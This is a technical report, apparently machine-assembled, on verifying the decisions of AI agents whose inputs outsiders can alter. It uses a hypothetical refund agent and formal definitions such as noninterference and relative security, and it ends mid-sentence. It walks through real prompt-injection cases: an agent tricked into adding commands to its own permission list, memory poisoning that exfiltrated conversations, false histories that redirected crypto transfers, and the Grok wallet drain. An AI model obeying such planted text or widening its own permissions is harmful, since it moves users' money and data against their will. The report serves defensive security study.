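# Verifying the decisions of AI agents that act on inputs an attacker can change

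## How a model's decision differs from a program's

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly calling tools such as email, databases or payment systems. Companies use agents to answer customers, settle disputes between buyers and sellers, and maintain software. Much of the text an agent reads comes from outsiders, some of whom want it to do things its owner forbids. Whoever approves the agent for use wants to know whether an outsider's text can cause a forbidden action. Engineers can often settle that question by proof for an ordinary program, but usually not for an agent, for several reasons that call for different remedies.

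### The agent loop

A language model continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and starts over. Developers turn this into an agent by putting the model in a loop:

1. Software assembles the context, meaning everything the model reads before it chooses an action: instructions, messages, documents, tool results and memory.
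2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to perform an operation, with named arguments.
3. The surrounding software runs the call.
4. The software adds the result to the context, and the loop begins again.

At step t, an agent has a context C(t), takes an action a(t) and receives a result r(t). The model defines a probability distribution over actions given C(t), and a(t) is a draw from that distribution. The next context, C(t+1), is C(t) with a(t) and r(t) added, so a sentence in an email that the agent opened at the first step can affect a payment at the fifth. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for systems that control agents' actions, separates the output of a call, which returns to the model, from its effect on the outside world. The effect makes errors serious because an email can't be unsent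 and a bank transfer can rarely be reversed.

A hypothetical shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent has three tools, which let it read the support mailbox, look up orders and approvals in the shop's records, and pay refunds. The shop allows it to pay a refund only if the department head has approved it and the amount is no more than $500. A customer emails to ask for $400 for a damaged order and says the department head has already approved the refund. The agent fetches this email with its first tool call, looks up the order with its second, and may pay the refund with its third.

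### The same decision as a program and as a model

A programmer could write the company's rule like this:

```
def may_pay(request, approval):
    return (signature_is_valid(approval, HEAD_KEY)
            and approval.order == request.order
            and request.amount <= approval.amount
            and request.amount <= 500)
```

The approval is a record that the department head signs digitally. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and anyone can check it. The customer's prose can't affect the function's result, because none of the function's arguments can contain it.

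In the agent's version, the context contains an English instruction to pay refunds of up to $500 that the department head has approved, followed by the order record and the customer's email. The model then produces either a payment call or a polite refusal. A good model will usually look up the approval record first, but this setup doesn't force it to, and the email's claim of approval is in the same context as the instruction that requires approval.

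Verifying the program requires a specification, fixed code and a claim about every possible input. The claim here is that, for every request and every approval record, if `may_pay` returns true, then the record carries the head's valid signature and concerns this order, and the amount is within both limits. This holds because `may_pay` joins these conditions with "and", so it returns true only when all of them are true. The proof covers infinitely many possible requests without trying any of them, whereas a test covers only the requests the tester thought of.

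Engineers can do the same for less trivial code. *SeQLean* (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify database queries. In one example, a query uses a user's entry to select names from a database. The proof shows that, for every possible database and every possible entry, the entry can narrow the results but never widen them.

A proof of this kind covers only the conditions in its specification. The rule above has no condition against reusing a record, so the same signed record could release the $400 twice and the proof would still be valid. But an auditor can read the specification, notice the gap and add a condition.

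### Four obstacles

Errico concludes that nobody can verify an agent's behaviour through code review, static analysis (examining code without running it) or traditional testing. He groups three reasons under the heading of non-deterministic behaviour: the model's outputs vary between runs, its reasoning is opaque, and its behaviour emerges from weights, prompts and documents together. He lists hostile input as a separate challenge. Only the variation between runs involves chance, but a reader could infer from the heading that a deterministic model would be verifiable.

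It helps to keep four obstacles apart:

- random variation between runs;
- opacity, meaning that nobody can read the model's rule off its weights;
- instructions and data that share one channel;
- a task that exists only in natural language.

**Random variation.** The program is deterministic, so it always gives the same output for the same input. A model in ordinary use is probabilistic, so the same input can lead to different outputs. Most of this variation comes from the random draw of the next token, which the temperature setting controls. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, but small numerical differences in the hardware can still change a result. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) notes that temperature 0 does not make a closed, hosted model deterministic, while users who run an open model on their own machines can make it so. Some hosted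 models come close. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of models that sort security alerts, one small model gave identical verdicts on 169 of 169 alerts when the researchers ran it again at temperature 0. A larger model that reasons before answering was less consistent.

Suppose the refund agent's developers remove every source of chance, so that the model always takes the same action in the same context. If it mistakenly issues a payment when the context includes the customer's email, it will repeat that mistake in every rerun. This arguably makes the mistake more useful to the attacker, who can try emails on a copy of the agent and send only one that works, though in practice dates and order numbers change the context slightly from case to case.

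*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 cases in which an outsider's text tampers with a task that an agent is already doing. In one case, which is similar to the refund agent, the platform's order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence claims $1,074.99. Five models ran at temperature 0 without any defence. Their attack success rates, the share of attacked runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, ranged from 11.1% to 23.2%. The models were therefore deceived even without random sampling, but each model faced each attack only once, so the results don't show how consistently the same attack would succeed if repeated. At temperature 0, the five-model average of 17% is roughly the share of attacks that work, not the chance that a given attack will work on the next try.

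*The Injection Paradox* (2026), a study of planted text that sways product recommendations, varied the models' temperature. With several kinds of planted text combined, GPT-4o-mini's recommendation rate was 67% at temperature 1.0 and 72% at 0.3. Without planted text, the rates were 17% and 18%, respectively. Across three models and all conditions, changing the temperature moved the rates by at most 8 percentage points.

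Random variation means testers have to repeat each test to learn how often each outcome occurs. Engineers can largely remove this variation, unlike the other three obstacles, but doing so doesn't make the refund agent any harder to deceive.

A model with fixed weights is literally fixed code, and its owner can inspect every number in it, but cannot read those numbers as a rule, the way an auditor reads `may_pay`. This is a matter of degree. Researchers have proved statements about some neural networks for whole regions of inputs, for instance that a classifier's answer stays the same under every small disturbance of an image. Such proofs are harder for language models, partly because the models are far larger and partly because the relevant inputs are harder to define. Unlike a small disturbance of an image, the set of all emails that claim an approval which never took place has no mathematical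 definition, so a prover would have no precise statement to prove even about a model it understood completely.

An untrusted input is any part of the context that someone other than the user or operator can influence. Prompt injection is an attack that changes an agent's behaviour through text placed in its context, usually in an untrusted input. This works because the model receives the operator's instructions and a customer's email as one sequence of tokens. Developers put markers around each part, but Bhattarai and Vu (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that the markers are also tokens, and an attacker can imitate them.

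Bhattarai and Vu define what real separation of commands from data would require. A trusted part of the system, outside the model, must classify each input as command or data by the authenticated channel it came through, never by what it looks like. The system must be able to check the classification before anything runs, and no input classified as data can trigger an operation reserved for commands. They also state a theorem that any separation a model learns from content alone is forgeable. Their proof is only a sketch, and it comes close to assuming its conclusion that, for any learned boundary, some text must exist that crosses it. For this report, the weaker claim that training doesn't guarantee the absence of such text is enough.

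Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, turned the question into a measurement. They take a task s, some data d and a short extra request x, and put x first among the data and then among the instructions. The separation score of a model g is the expected difference between its two output distributions:

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

A model that only joins its inputs together scores 0 for separation, because it cannot distinguish the two placements. On a test set of 9,160 such combinations, every model tested fell well short of high separation. In one demonstration, a model acting as an email client was told to summarise messages and not to obey any request inside them. When a colleague's harmless note asked for a confirmation, the model sent one, so the failure occurred without an attacker.

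Those models are now old, and newer ones resist crude attempts much better. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, the researchers planted simple instructions in the log fields that an attacker can write to. Even when they filled every such field in the attack's own events, the planted text caused the small model to wrongly close only one case. It caused the larger model to close none, and that model rated some of the doctored cases as more suspicious. The researchers call this a weak test because the planted strings were fixed in advance. Other researchers have tried to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the numerical representation of data tokens so that they differ from instruction tokens from the start, which makes it easier for the model to keep the two apart but does not guarantee that it will.

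**A task stated only in natural language.** A customer's email can do harm even if the refund agent perfectly separates instructions from data. If the email says that the department head gave approval, the agent correctly receives that claim as data but must still decide how to use it. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues count planted content as an attack when it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. In their tests, false statements about the rules succeeded more often (21.2% on average) than content that directly demanded the outcome (15.0%).

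The programmer who wrote `may_pay` had to define what "approved" means, and chose a signed record for the same order. The English instruction doesn't define it, so the model decides each time whether a forwarded message, a remark in last week's thread or an approval for a similar order counts. People find such questions hard too. When two annotators checked 111 draft cases for Zhang and colleagues, they agreed only 84.7% of the time on whether the user's request settled the disputed decision against the attacker, or named the record that settles it. In every case kept after this review, the request does settle the matter, but the attacks still succeeded at the rates above. Clear wording therefore helps people judge the decision more than it protects the agent. Sometimes the context also lacks the information an agent would need to tell a true claim from a false one, which makes some errors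 provably unavoidable.

### Why SQL injection had a cure

Security engineers have dealt with the mixing of instructions and data before. Early websites queried their databases by joining a fixed piece of SQL, a database query language, to whatever the visitor had typed. Certain characters mark the end of a value in SQL, so a visitor who typed them could have the rest of the entry parsed as part of the command, and could read or change the whole database. This attack, called SQL injection, resembles prompt injection and influenced its name. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) says that its authors first wrote of "command injection" in 2022, and that the programmer Simon Willison independently introduced the term "prompt injection".

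Parameterized queries solved SQL injection. The program first sends the database a query with placeholders, and the database fixes the query's structure. The visitor's entry arrives separately and fills a placeholder, so the database cannot parse it as a command, whatever characters it contains. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups this with the defenses against two related flaws. Processors stopped many buffer overflows, in which data spills into a program's control state, by not executing memory marked as data. Browsers and websites contained cross-site scripting, in which a visitor's text becomes active code on a page, by encoding that text and restricting where code may come from. In all three cases, engineers had also tried to recognise malicious input, but what worked was changing the structure.

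The cure for SQL injection depends on SQL having a grammar that lets a parser determine, for every string, which parts are commands and which are values. *SeQLean* uses the same distinction to define the property it proves. Two visitors who enter different names get different answers, and a parser-level definition lets the proof treat this as a difference in data rather than behaviour. Natural language has no grammar that separates commands from values. The same sentence can be an order in one email and a quotation in the next, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they occur.

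In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it leads defenders to wait for an equivalent fix. The article argues that a model only ever predicts the next token, and that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. It proposes treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can manipulate into using privileges the outsider lacks.

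The comparison also slightly overstates what parameterized queries do. They guarantee the structure of the query but not the truth of what the visitor typed. A customer can still enter someone else's order number, and the program needs a check like `may_pay` to stop that false claim from succeeding. An equivalent of parameterized queries for models would be a great advance, but the refund agent would still have to decide whether to believe the email.

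### A probabilistic trusted computing base

A system's trusted computing base consists of the parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. For the program, these are the function, the signature check, the department head's key and the machine they run on. The shop's website is not part of the base, because bugs in it don't put the refund rule at risk. Engineers try to keep the base small because they have to verify everything in it.

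In the refund agent, the payment tool acts on whatever call the model makes, so the model is part of the trusted computing base. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) start their critique of agent security from this point. They write that hoping for a model that is always helpful and harmless is like hoping for such software, and that security engineers have long planned for software that is neither. They identify four challenges that agents pose to classical security engineering.

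When a model serves as the security monitor, the trusted computing base becomes probabilistic, and some researchers argue that a determined, patient attacker can always find a way past such a base. For example, a monitor that is right 99% of the time would be excellent for most jobs but is poor for this one, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Assuming independence favors the defender, because a real attacker studies the failures and looks for inputs on which the monitor errs. If the monitor is deterministic, one such input keeps working.

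*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes language models from cryptography, which is also probabilistic because anybody could guess a signature. Cryptographic components come with a bound on the attacker's chances. The bound rests on the hardness of a mathematical problem, so a clever search gains almost nothing over blind guessing. Nobody has such a bound for a language model. A reliability figure such as 99% would be an average over somebody's test inputs, and the attacker's inputs do not come from that set.

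Their next challenge is that the security policy, the written rules on which actions are allowed under which conditions, changes with the task. An administrator can set file permissions once for a whole office. A general assistant needs different permissions for booking a flight than for filing taxes, and often the only statement of which ones is a sentence or two from the user. The boundary to guard is also fuzzy. Programs can make requests of an operating system only through a fixed list of calls, but nobody can list every web address that is safe for an agent to visit. Finally, agents take on new instructions while they run. An agent that reads a manual to learn how to use a service must follow the manual, much as a program may load new code while running. Banning all instructions found in data would make the agent useless for such work.

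These challenges affect some agents more than others. The refund agent has three tools and one rule about money, so its policy hardly changes and its boundary is fairly sharp. It also has little need to take instructions from emails. But it still faces one challenge in full, because the payment depends on how a model interprets the email.

Designers disagree about whether a language model belongs in an agent's trusted computing base. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, includes two classifiers built on language models in the base and lists this among its limitations. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) keeps all language models outside and lets their outputs take effect only after passing deterministic checks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, counts the model's weights and system prompt as part of the base but treats the model's output as untrusted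 code. Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) want the model treated as untrusted throughout.

Whether the model belongs to the trusted computing base depends on which property the base is supposed to secure, and specifying that property resolves part of the disagreement. Suppose the shop changes the payment tool so that it runs `may_pay` before every transfer and refuses when the function returns false. The tool is then a simple reference monitor, a check outside the model on each action. The model is no longer part of the trusted computing base for the rule about approved refunds, and the short proof applies again, whatever the email contains. The model is still part of the base for anything that `may_pay` does not examine, such as what the agent tells the customer about somebody else's order.

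## Listing the decisions, the inputs that reach them and the rules they must meet

What belongs to the trusted computing base depends on the property it has to secure, so anyone who verifies an agent must first write the properties down. For an agent, these are rules about its actions, and an engineer can find them in four steps:

1. List every action that has an effect outside the agent.
2. For each action, trace which inputs can influence whether the agent takes it and with which arguments.
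3. For each input, record who can write to it.
4. State the rule that the action must satisfy.

### Filling in the inventory

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, list decisions by individual tool call, because a tool call turns a model's plan into an effect that others can see. Their definition includes calls that only read something. These belong on the list because a harmless-looking request can carry information out. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, once needed a person's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not for `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe how text hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and send them out inside the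 address it pinged. The list should also include the agent's final answer, which reaches somebody without a tool call.

Tracing influence is quick for an agent without defences, because everything in the context can influence every later action. Markers around untrusted text don't change this, because nothing in the model's arithmetic forces the influence of untrusted tokens on the output to zero (Alpay and Alpay, 2026, *AgentSecBench*). Engineers can shorten the list of inputs for an action only by building the agent so that some of them cannot reach it.

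For the invented refund agent, the inventory might look like this:

| Action | Inputs that can influence it | Who can write to them | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an email | Senders and subject lines in the mailbox | Anyone with an email address | Open only messages in the support mailbox |
| Look up an order or approval | The open email | The customer, or someone using the customer's address | Look up only orders that belong to the sender |
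| Pay a refund | The email, the order record, the approval record | As above for the email; shop staff for the order, and the customer for its delivery note; the department head for the approval | The head approved a refund for this order, the amount is within the approval and within $500, and no earlier refund used the same approval |
| Answer the customer | All of the above | All of the above | Reveal nothing about other customers' orders, and promise no refund that the shop has not approved |

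The shop's instructions and the tool descriptions influence all four actions. The shop writes the instructions, but an outside supplier may write the descriptions.

Filling in the table already exposes some problems. The customer typed part of the order record, which could be mistaken for the shop's own data. The rule for lookups depends on knowing who sent an email, which the sender's address alone doesn't establish. The payment rule now also forbids using an approval twice, but `may_pay` doesn't check for this.

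Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two graphs separate. A delegation graph shows who gave authority to whom, from the human user and the operator down to the agent, its sub-agents and its tools. A provenance graph shows where content came from and where it can flow. The support mailbox appears in both, because the agent needs authority to read it and its contents come from strangers. An engineer who draws only the delegation graph will see that the agent may open the mailbox and could easily conclude that its contents are safe.

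### The channels

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, divide the context at time t into four parts:

c(t) = (p(t), d(t), k, h(t))

Here p(t) is what users type, d(t) is outside data, k is fixed knowledge and h(t) is the history of earlier interactions. An attacker may be able to change p(t), d(t) or h(t), and changing each one is a different kind of attack.

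User messages usually get the most trust. This is reasonable for a private assistant but not for a public chatbot, where the user may be the attacker. The refund agent's customers don't use this channel, and the agent reads their emails as data through the mailbox tool.

Outside data includes retrieved documents, such as web pages and emails, and the results of other tools, such as searches and database lookups. Alpay and Alpay separate the two because a tool result often bears directly on what the agent should do next, so the agent is more likely to treat it as an authority. *SoK* notes that outsiders can also put text aimed at an agent in the name of a cryptocurrency token, the description of a contract or the memo on a transaction.

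Tool descriptions are inputs too, though they are easy to overlook because they look like part of the software. An agent reads them to learn what each tool does and how to call it, so they work as instructions. *PACE* (2026), a defence that acts where an agent calls its tools, assumes that the attacker writes the tool description. Many people write these descriptions. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

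If an agent saves notes or past conversations, a single successful attack can affect later sessions, because the agent rereads the saved text when the original email or web page is no longer there to arouse suspicion. Messages from other agents raise a similar problem, because a sub-agent's summary may be mostly text that a stranger wrote.

A model's decision can depend on the order of its inputs as well as their content. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, asked seven language models to allow, block or escalate 98 proposed actions, then presented the same evidence in a different order. Six of the models changed their decision on 17% to 91% of the actions, and the most stable one, Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed its decision on 7%. Whoever assembles the evidence therefore belongs in the inventory, because they can influence the decision without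 altering a word.

### Who decides where an input came from

The inventory labels each input with its source, and later defences rely on these labels. Narisetty and colleagues describe many of these defences in terms of K. J. Biba's 1977 integrity model. In that model, a component that reads less trusted data drops to the trust level of that data, and a component at a low level may not change anything at a higher one. Under these rules, the refund agent loses the authority to pay as soon as it opens a customer's email, and only a trusted input, such as the department head's signed approval, can restore it. If someone labels the email as trusted by mistake, the agent keeps its authority and the rules don't stop the email from causing a payment.

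Whatever assigns the labels is therefore part of the trusted computing base. Narisetty and colleagues found that every system they surveyed under-specified how labels are assigned. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, has machine-checked proofs for the core that checks each call, but the proofs assume that the application correctly supplies the effects of each tool, the classification of each source and the approvals.

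Software can label a message by the channel it arrived through, but people using that channel may pass on text that someone else wrote. Suppose a shop employee pastes a customer's email into the agent's instructions and asks the agent to handle it. The customer's text now carries the employee's label. No check on the channel can catch this, because the employee did send the message. The shop could give employees a separate way to attach quoted text, or it could never treat anything typed into the chat as an approval. The second option is safer because it doesn't depend on employees remembering to attach quoted text separately.

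Even a trusted tool can return text written by an attacker. *Agenra* warns of this for retrieval tools, and *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) makes the same point about a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders. A label should therefore depend on who wrote the content. For the refund agent, this means labelling the delivery note separately from the rest of the order record.

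According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES, a system that tracks such labels, trusts data that someone forgot to label. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted seems safer, because a missing label then blocks a legitimate refund, and somebody fixes the label when the customer complains. If the data is trusted by default, the mistake goes unnoticed until an attacker finds it. However, if an agent with the stricter default keeps blocking ordinary work, its owner will be tempted to mark whole sources as trusted.

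Labels also have to stay attached when data is processed. When the agent summarises an email, the summary should keep the customer's label, even though the agent wrote the sentences. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) requires labels on sensitive data to persist across sessions. If the agent has a memory, labels on untrusted data must persist too.

### Four deceived agents

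Christodorescu and colleagues examine eleven published attacks on real agents. In all eleven, information flowed where it should not have, either from an outsider into the agent's decisions or from the user's private data to an outsider. Two of them show how an inventory could have helped.

Amp, Sourcegraph's programming agent, could edit its own settings file, which listed the commands it was allowed to run without asking. An attacker's text in the agent's context led it to add commands to that list, and those commands then ran on the developer's machine. Programming agents routinely edit files, so an inventory with a single line for "edit a file" would not have shown the danger. The decision to change the settings file needed its own line, with a rule that the agent may never alter the settings that define its permissions.

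In ChatGPT's app for Apple computers, text from an untrusted document or website could enter the app's long-term memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose address contained them. Neither the decision to save a memory nor the decision to load an image had an adequate rule. The deployed fix limits image loading by checking which addresses the app may contact. For the memory, Christodorescu and colleagues suggest cleaning the data before storing it or asking the user to confirm it.

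Patlan and colleagues attacked ElizaOS, a framework for agents that trade and transfer cryptocurrency. They connected an agent to a wallet and an account on the social network X. When a reply on X asked for money, the agent sent it, first on a test network and then with real funds. Marking the replies as untrusted data stopped this attack. But ElizaOS kept its conversations with all users on all platforms in one database, so the researchers planted a false history through the chat service Discord. When a user later asked for a transfer on X, the agent sent the money to the attacker's address instead of the one the user had given.

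The blockchain executed exactly what the agent had signed. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) proves that a deployed system either carries out exactly the transaction it showed the user, once, or does nothing. It also argues that no comparable guarantee is available that the agent did what the user meant. Verifying that an order was executed correctly is useful, but it doesn't show who chose the recipient. A rule in *PerMIT* (2026), a system for protecting agents' memory, addresses this gap by allowing untrusted text to determine a sensitive action only if the user has approved the specific value that the action will use. ElizaOS had no such rule for the recipient's address.

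In a larger test, Patlan and colleagues gave agents more than 150 blockchain tasks. On the most advanced model, attacks through outside data almost never worked, but false memories succeeded 55.1% of the time. The latter figure assumes that the attacker has already written to the memory, and the models date from early 2025. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) reports 20 newer runs in which Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude Haiku model operated a wallet. Six of the ten tasks contained planted text. Most of the attacks failed, although the smaller model said it had tried to obey two before a safety filter intervened. The attack that succeeded offered fake infrastructure that matched the user's request. The sample is small, and the agents knew they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful. Still, the results suggest that better models now resist the cruder requests and that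 the attacks that still succeed look like legitimate work.

The last case involves two agents. In May 2026 an attacker used a message on X to get Grok, xAI's chatbot, to issue an order to Bankrbot, an agent that manages cryptocurrency wallets. Bankrbot then moved 3 billion tokens out of Grok's wallet. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values them at $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the wallet had no administrator at xAI and took its orders entirely from Grok's public account, and that about 80% of the money has come back. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* treats the incident as a failure of access control and notes that Bankr's documentation describes protections such as a read-only mode. Bankrbot accepted Grok's post as an order from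 the wallet's owner, although a stranger had caused it. The missing rule is that a message between agents should have no more authority than the least trusted text behind it.

### Three kinds of rule

The rules in these cases differ in what they require and how they can be checked. Sorting them by kind before testing is useful because evidence that shows whether an agent meets one kind of rule may be irrelevant to another.

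A limit on single actions says which calls the agent may make, given the records at that moment. If a(t) is the action at step t and s(t) is the state of the records, the rule has this form:

for every run and every step t, permitted(a(t), s(t)) is true

The payment rule in the table is of this kind. A single payment without an approval breaks the rule whatever happens in other runs, so one run is enough to show a violation, and an auditor can judge each run separately from its log. A proof about the checking code, as with `may_pay`, can show that the rule always holds, which no number of runs without violations can do.

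Such rules must be precise about an action's arguments. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply to an email, and the approval permits the next message that the agent sends, whatever it contains. An injected instruction then uses that approval to send private data instead. Having the user approve the exact text of the reply prevents this. Limits on single actions also don't cap the total. An agent that may pay $500 at a time can still pay out $50,000 in a hundred refunds. A rule of this form can cap the total because the records s(t) can include earlier payments, but Surapani and colleagues list the lack of such cumulative limits among the main gaps in current systems.

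Noninterference is the property that changing untrusted input does not change a protected part of the system's behaviour. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced it in 1982. People often use it for secrecy, where changing a secret must not change what an observer sees. For an agent's payments, the relevant version concerns integrity. Let T be the trusted inputs, U and U′ two versions of the untrusted ones, and A the protected actions that result. A deterministic agent satisfies noninterference if

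A(T, U) = A(T, U′) for all T, U and U′

For a probabilistic agent, the two versions must give the same distribution of protected actions:

Pr[A = a | T, U] = Pr[A = a | T, U′] for every possible a

No single run can violate this rule, because the rule is about a difference between runs. Bounite and Iklassov explain that a pair of runs can reveal a violation if the system is deterministic, but a probabilistic system requires a comparison of frequencies. In their example, the agent makes a certain payment with probability 0.5 after one email and 0.6 after another. Two runs with different emails disagree half the time (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6), and so do two runs with the first email (2 × 0.5 × 0.5), so a tester who only counts disagreements sees nothing unusual. Counting payments can reveal the difference, but it takes roughly 390 runs with each email to have an 80% chance of detecting it at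 the usual 5% false-alarm rate. Finding no difference between the tested emails is also little evidence about untested ones.

Strict noninterference would make the refund agent useless. An email that requests a refund and an email that asks about opening hours ought to lead to different payments. Alpay and Alpay therefore define a version with permitted leakage. A function L picks out the part of the untrusted input that may affect the outcome. If O is an attacker's input and O₀ is a harmless one with the same permitted content, then the probability of a forbidden outcome may differ by at most a small number ε:

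| Pr[forbidden | O] − Pr[forbidden | O₀] | ≤ ε whenever L(O) = L(O₀)

For the refund agent, L could return the order number and the amount requested. Two emails that ask for $400 for the same order must then lead to the same forbidden payments, to within ε, even if one email also says that the department head has approved the refund. If ε is 0.01, a thousand malicious emails may still cause ten forbidden payments.

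Alpay and Alpay estimate the difference by running each attack alongside a harmless control and subtracting the rate at which the forbidden outcome occurs in the control. They detect outcomes by searching for exact marker strings, so a positive result proves a violation, but a result of zero doesn't rule one out because the agent could have paraphrased the secret. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) applies a similar comparison to ordinary probabilistic programs. It samples runs with each value of a secret and checks whether the probabilities of a given output are within ε of each other. *PACE* uses probabilistic noninterference as a standard for comparison without claiming to achieve it, and assumes that a defender cannot list all possible contexts.

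Some systems enforce noninterference by design, and the evidence for it is a proof. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a small programming language for agents, has a machine-checked proof of a slightly weaker property, in which untrusted input may affect whether a program finishes but nothing else that is protected. The proof also limits how much the results can differ between two untrusted inputs. The statistical distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. If a program fails to finish 2% of the time with one input and 4% with the other, the distance is at most 3%. As with *Agenra*, the guarantee depends on the inputs being labelled correctly.

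A limit on single actions does not imply noninterference. With `may_pay` inside the payment tool, no email can cause an unapproved refund, but a sentence in an email might still cause the agent to skip a refund the department head approved. Withholding a payment never breaks the limit, yet noninterference fails because untrusted text has changed what the agent paid. The shop should decide whether it cares about this before anyone designs the tests.

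Choosing L is hard. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* requires a decision to depend only on the task-relevant content of untrusted data. For a refund, that content includes the order number, which is easy to extract, but also the customer's description of the damage, which may be a lie.

This leads to the last kind of rule, appropriateness in context. Let w be the true state of the world and N(w) the set of actions that the norms of the situation allow in it. The rule is then

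for every run and every step t, a(t) belongs to N(w)

This resembles a limit on single actions, but it depends on w, which includes facts that may not be in any record, rather than only on the records s(t), which a program can read. If the shop's policy is to refund only goods that arrived damaged, refunding an undamaged lamp is inappropriate even if the approval has a valid signature. No number of runs can establish what happened to the lamp, so somebody has to inspect it, find a delivery photo or ask the courier. Contextual integrity, a theory that judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting, is one way to state rules of this kind for private data.

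### Relative security

To specify permitted leakage, somebody must write down, for each task, what untrusted input may influence or what the agent may disclose. Dongol proposes a definition for leaks of private data that does not require this list. The idea comes from research on processors that run instructions ahead of time, where engineers check whether running ahead leaks anything that ordinary execution would not.

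The definition compares two agents that follow the same plan under the same monitor. One contains the real language model, which may obey instructions in untrusted content. The other, the reference agent, contains a model that never does. A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker sends the same inputs and the user's secrets differ, and the attacker sees different results. In symbols, runs r₁ and r₂ leak the difference between secrets σ₁ and σ₂ if

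secrets(r₁) = σ₁, secrets(r₂) = σ₂, inputs(r₁) = inputs(r₂), and observations(r₁) ≠ observations(r₂)

The real agent is relatively secure if, for every leak it has, the reference agent has a leak between the same two secrets, starting from the same memory and trusted inputs. The attacker may give the reference agent different inputs.

Suppose Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. Instead of requesting one, an attacker emails an instruction to reveal the calendar, and the agent obeys. Noninterference rejects this agent, but it would also reject the same agent answering honest requests. Relative security accepts it, even though its model obeyed an injected instruction, because the attacker gained nothing he couldn't have learned by asking for a meeting. Now suppose the agent can also read a password reset code, and the injected instruction makes it send that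 too. Relative security then fails, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

The freedom to choose different inputs for the reference agent creates a weakness, which Dongol illustrates with a guessing service. The reference agent reads a guess from the attacker and says only whether it matches a secret. An injection makes the real agent send the whole secret. The real agent still counts as relatively secure, because the attacker could have told any two secrets apart by sending one of them to the reference agent as a guess. Uniform relative security removes this weakness by requiring a fixed translation from the attacker's inputs to the reference agent's inputs, chosen without knowledge of the secrets. The translation fixes one guess, so the reference agent gives the same answer for any two secrets that differ from that guess. The real agent sends different messages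 for those two secrets, so it fails the uniform definition.

Checking whether an agent meets the definition means comparing two runs of the real agent with two of the reference agent for all possible secrets and inputs, which requires a proof. Dongol gives proofs or refutations for 25 small example agents in Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking proofs. A relatively secure agent may still be useless, since a monitor that denies every call also meets the definition. Somebody therefore has to check separately that the agent completes its tasks.

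The definition does not cover the refund agent. It applies to agents whose plan is fixed before they read anything untrusted, but the refund agent's model chooses every call. It also concerns leaks, while the shop is mainly worried about wrong payments. The shop could still use a similar comparison to test whether an email can cause a payment that no honest email could have caused under the same approvals. If the department head has approved $400 for the order, a customer who lies about something else in the email gains nothing, because a plain request would have released the same money. If there is no approval, any payment fails the test.

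## When the context cannot show whether an action is legitimate

Whether an action is appropriate may depend on facts that are not in any record. An agent can therefore read everything available to it, reason well and still be unable to tell a legitimate payment from a fraudulent one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that this will increasingly limit defences. Most current defences try to separate instructions from data, but an attacker can also misrepresent the situation without giving any instruction. An agent that cannot check what it is told must either act on some false claims or reject some true ones.

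### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their account on contextual integrity, the theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. The theory judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. For example, a patient may tell a doctor about an illness, but the doctor may not tell the patient's employer. Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* describes each flow by five parameters: sender, recipient, subject, information type and transmission principle. Privacy in Context's *Interactive Glossary* describes the transmission principle as a condition governing the flow, such as the patient's consent.

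Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply these parameters to an agent's actions as well as to disclosures. The invented refund agent might receive an email that asks for $400 and cites the department head's approval:

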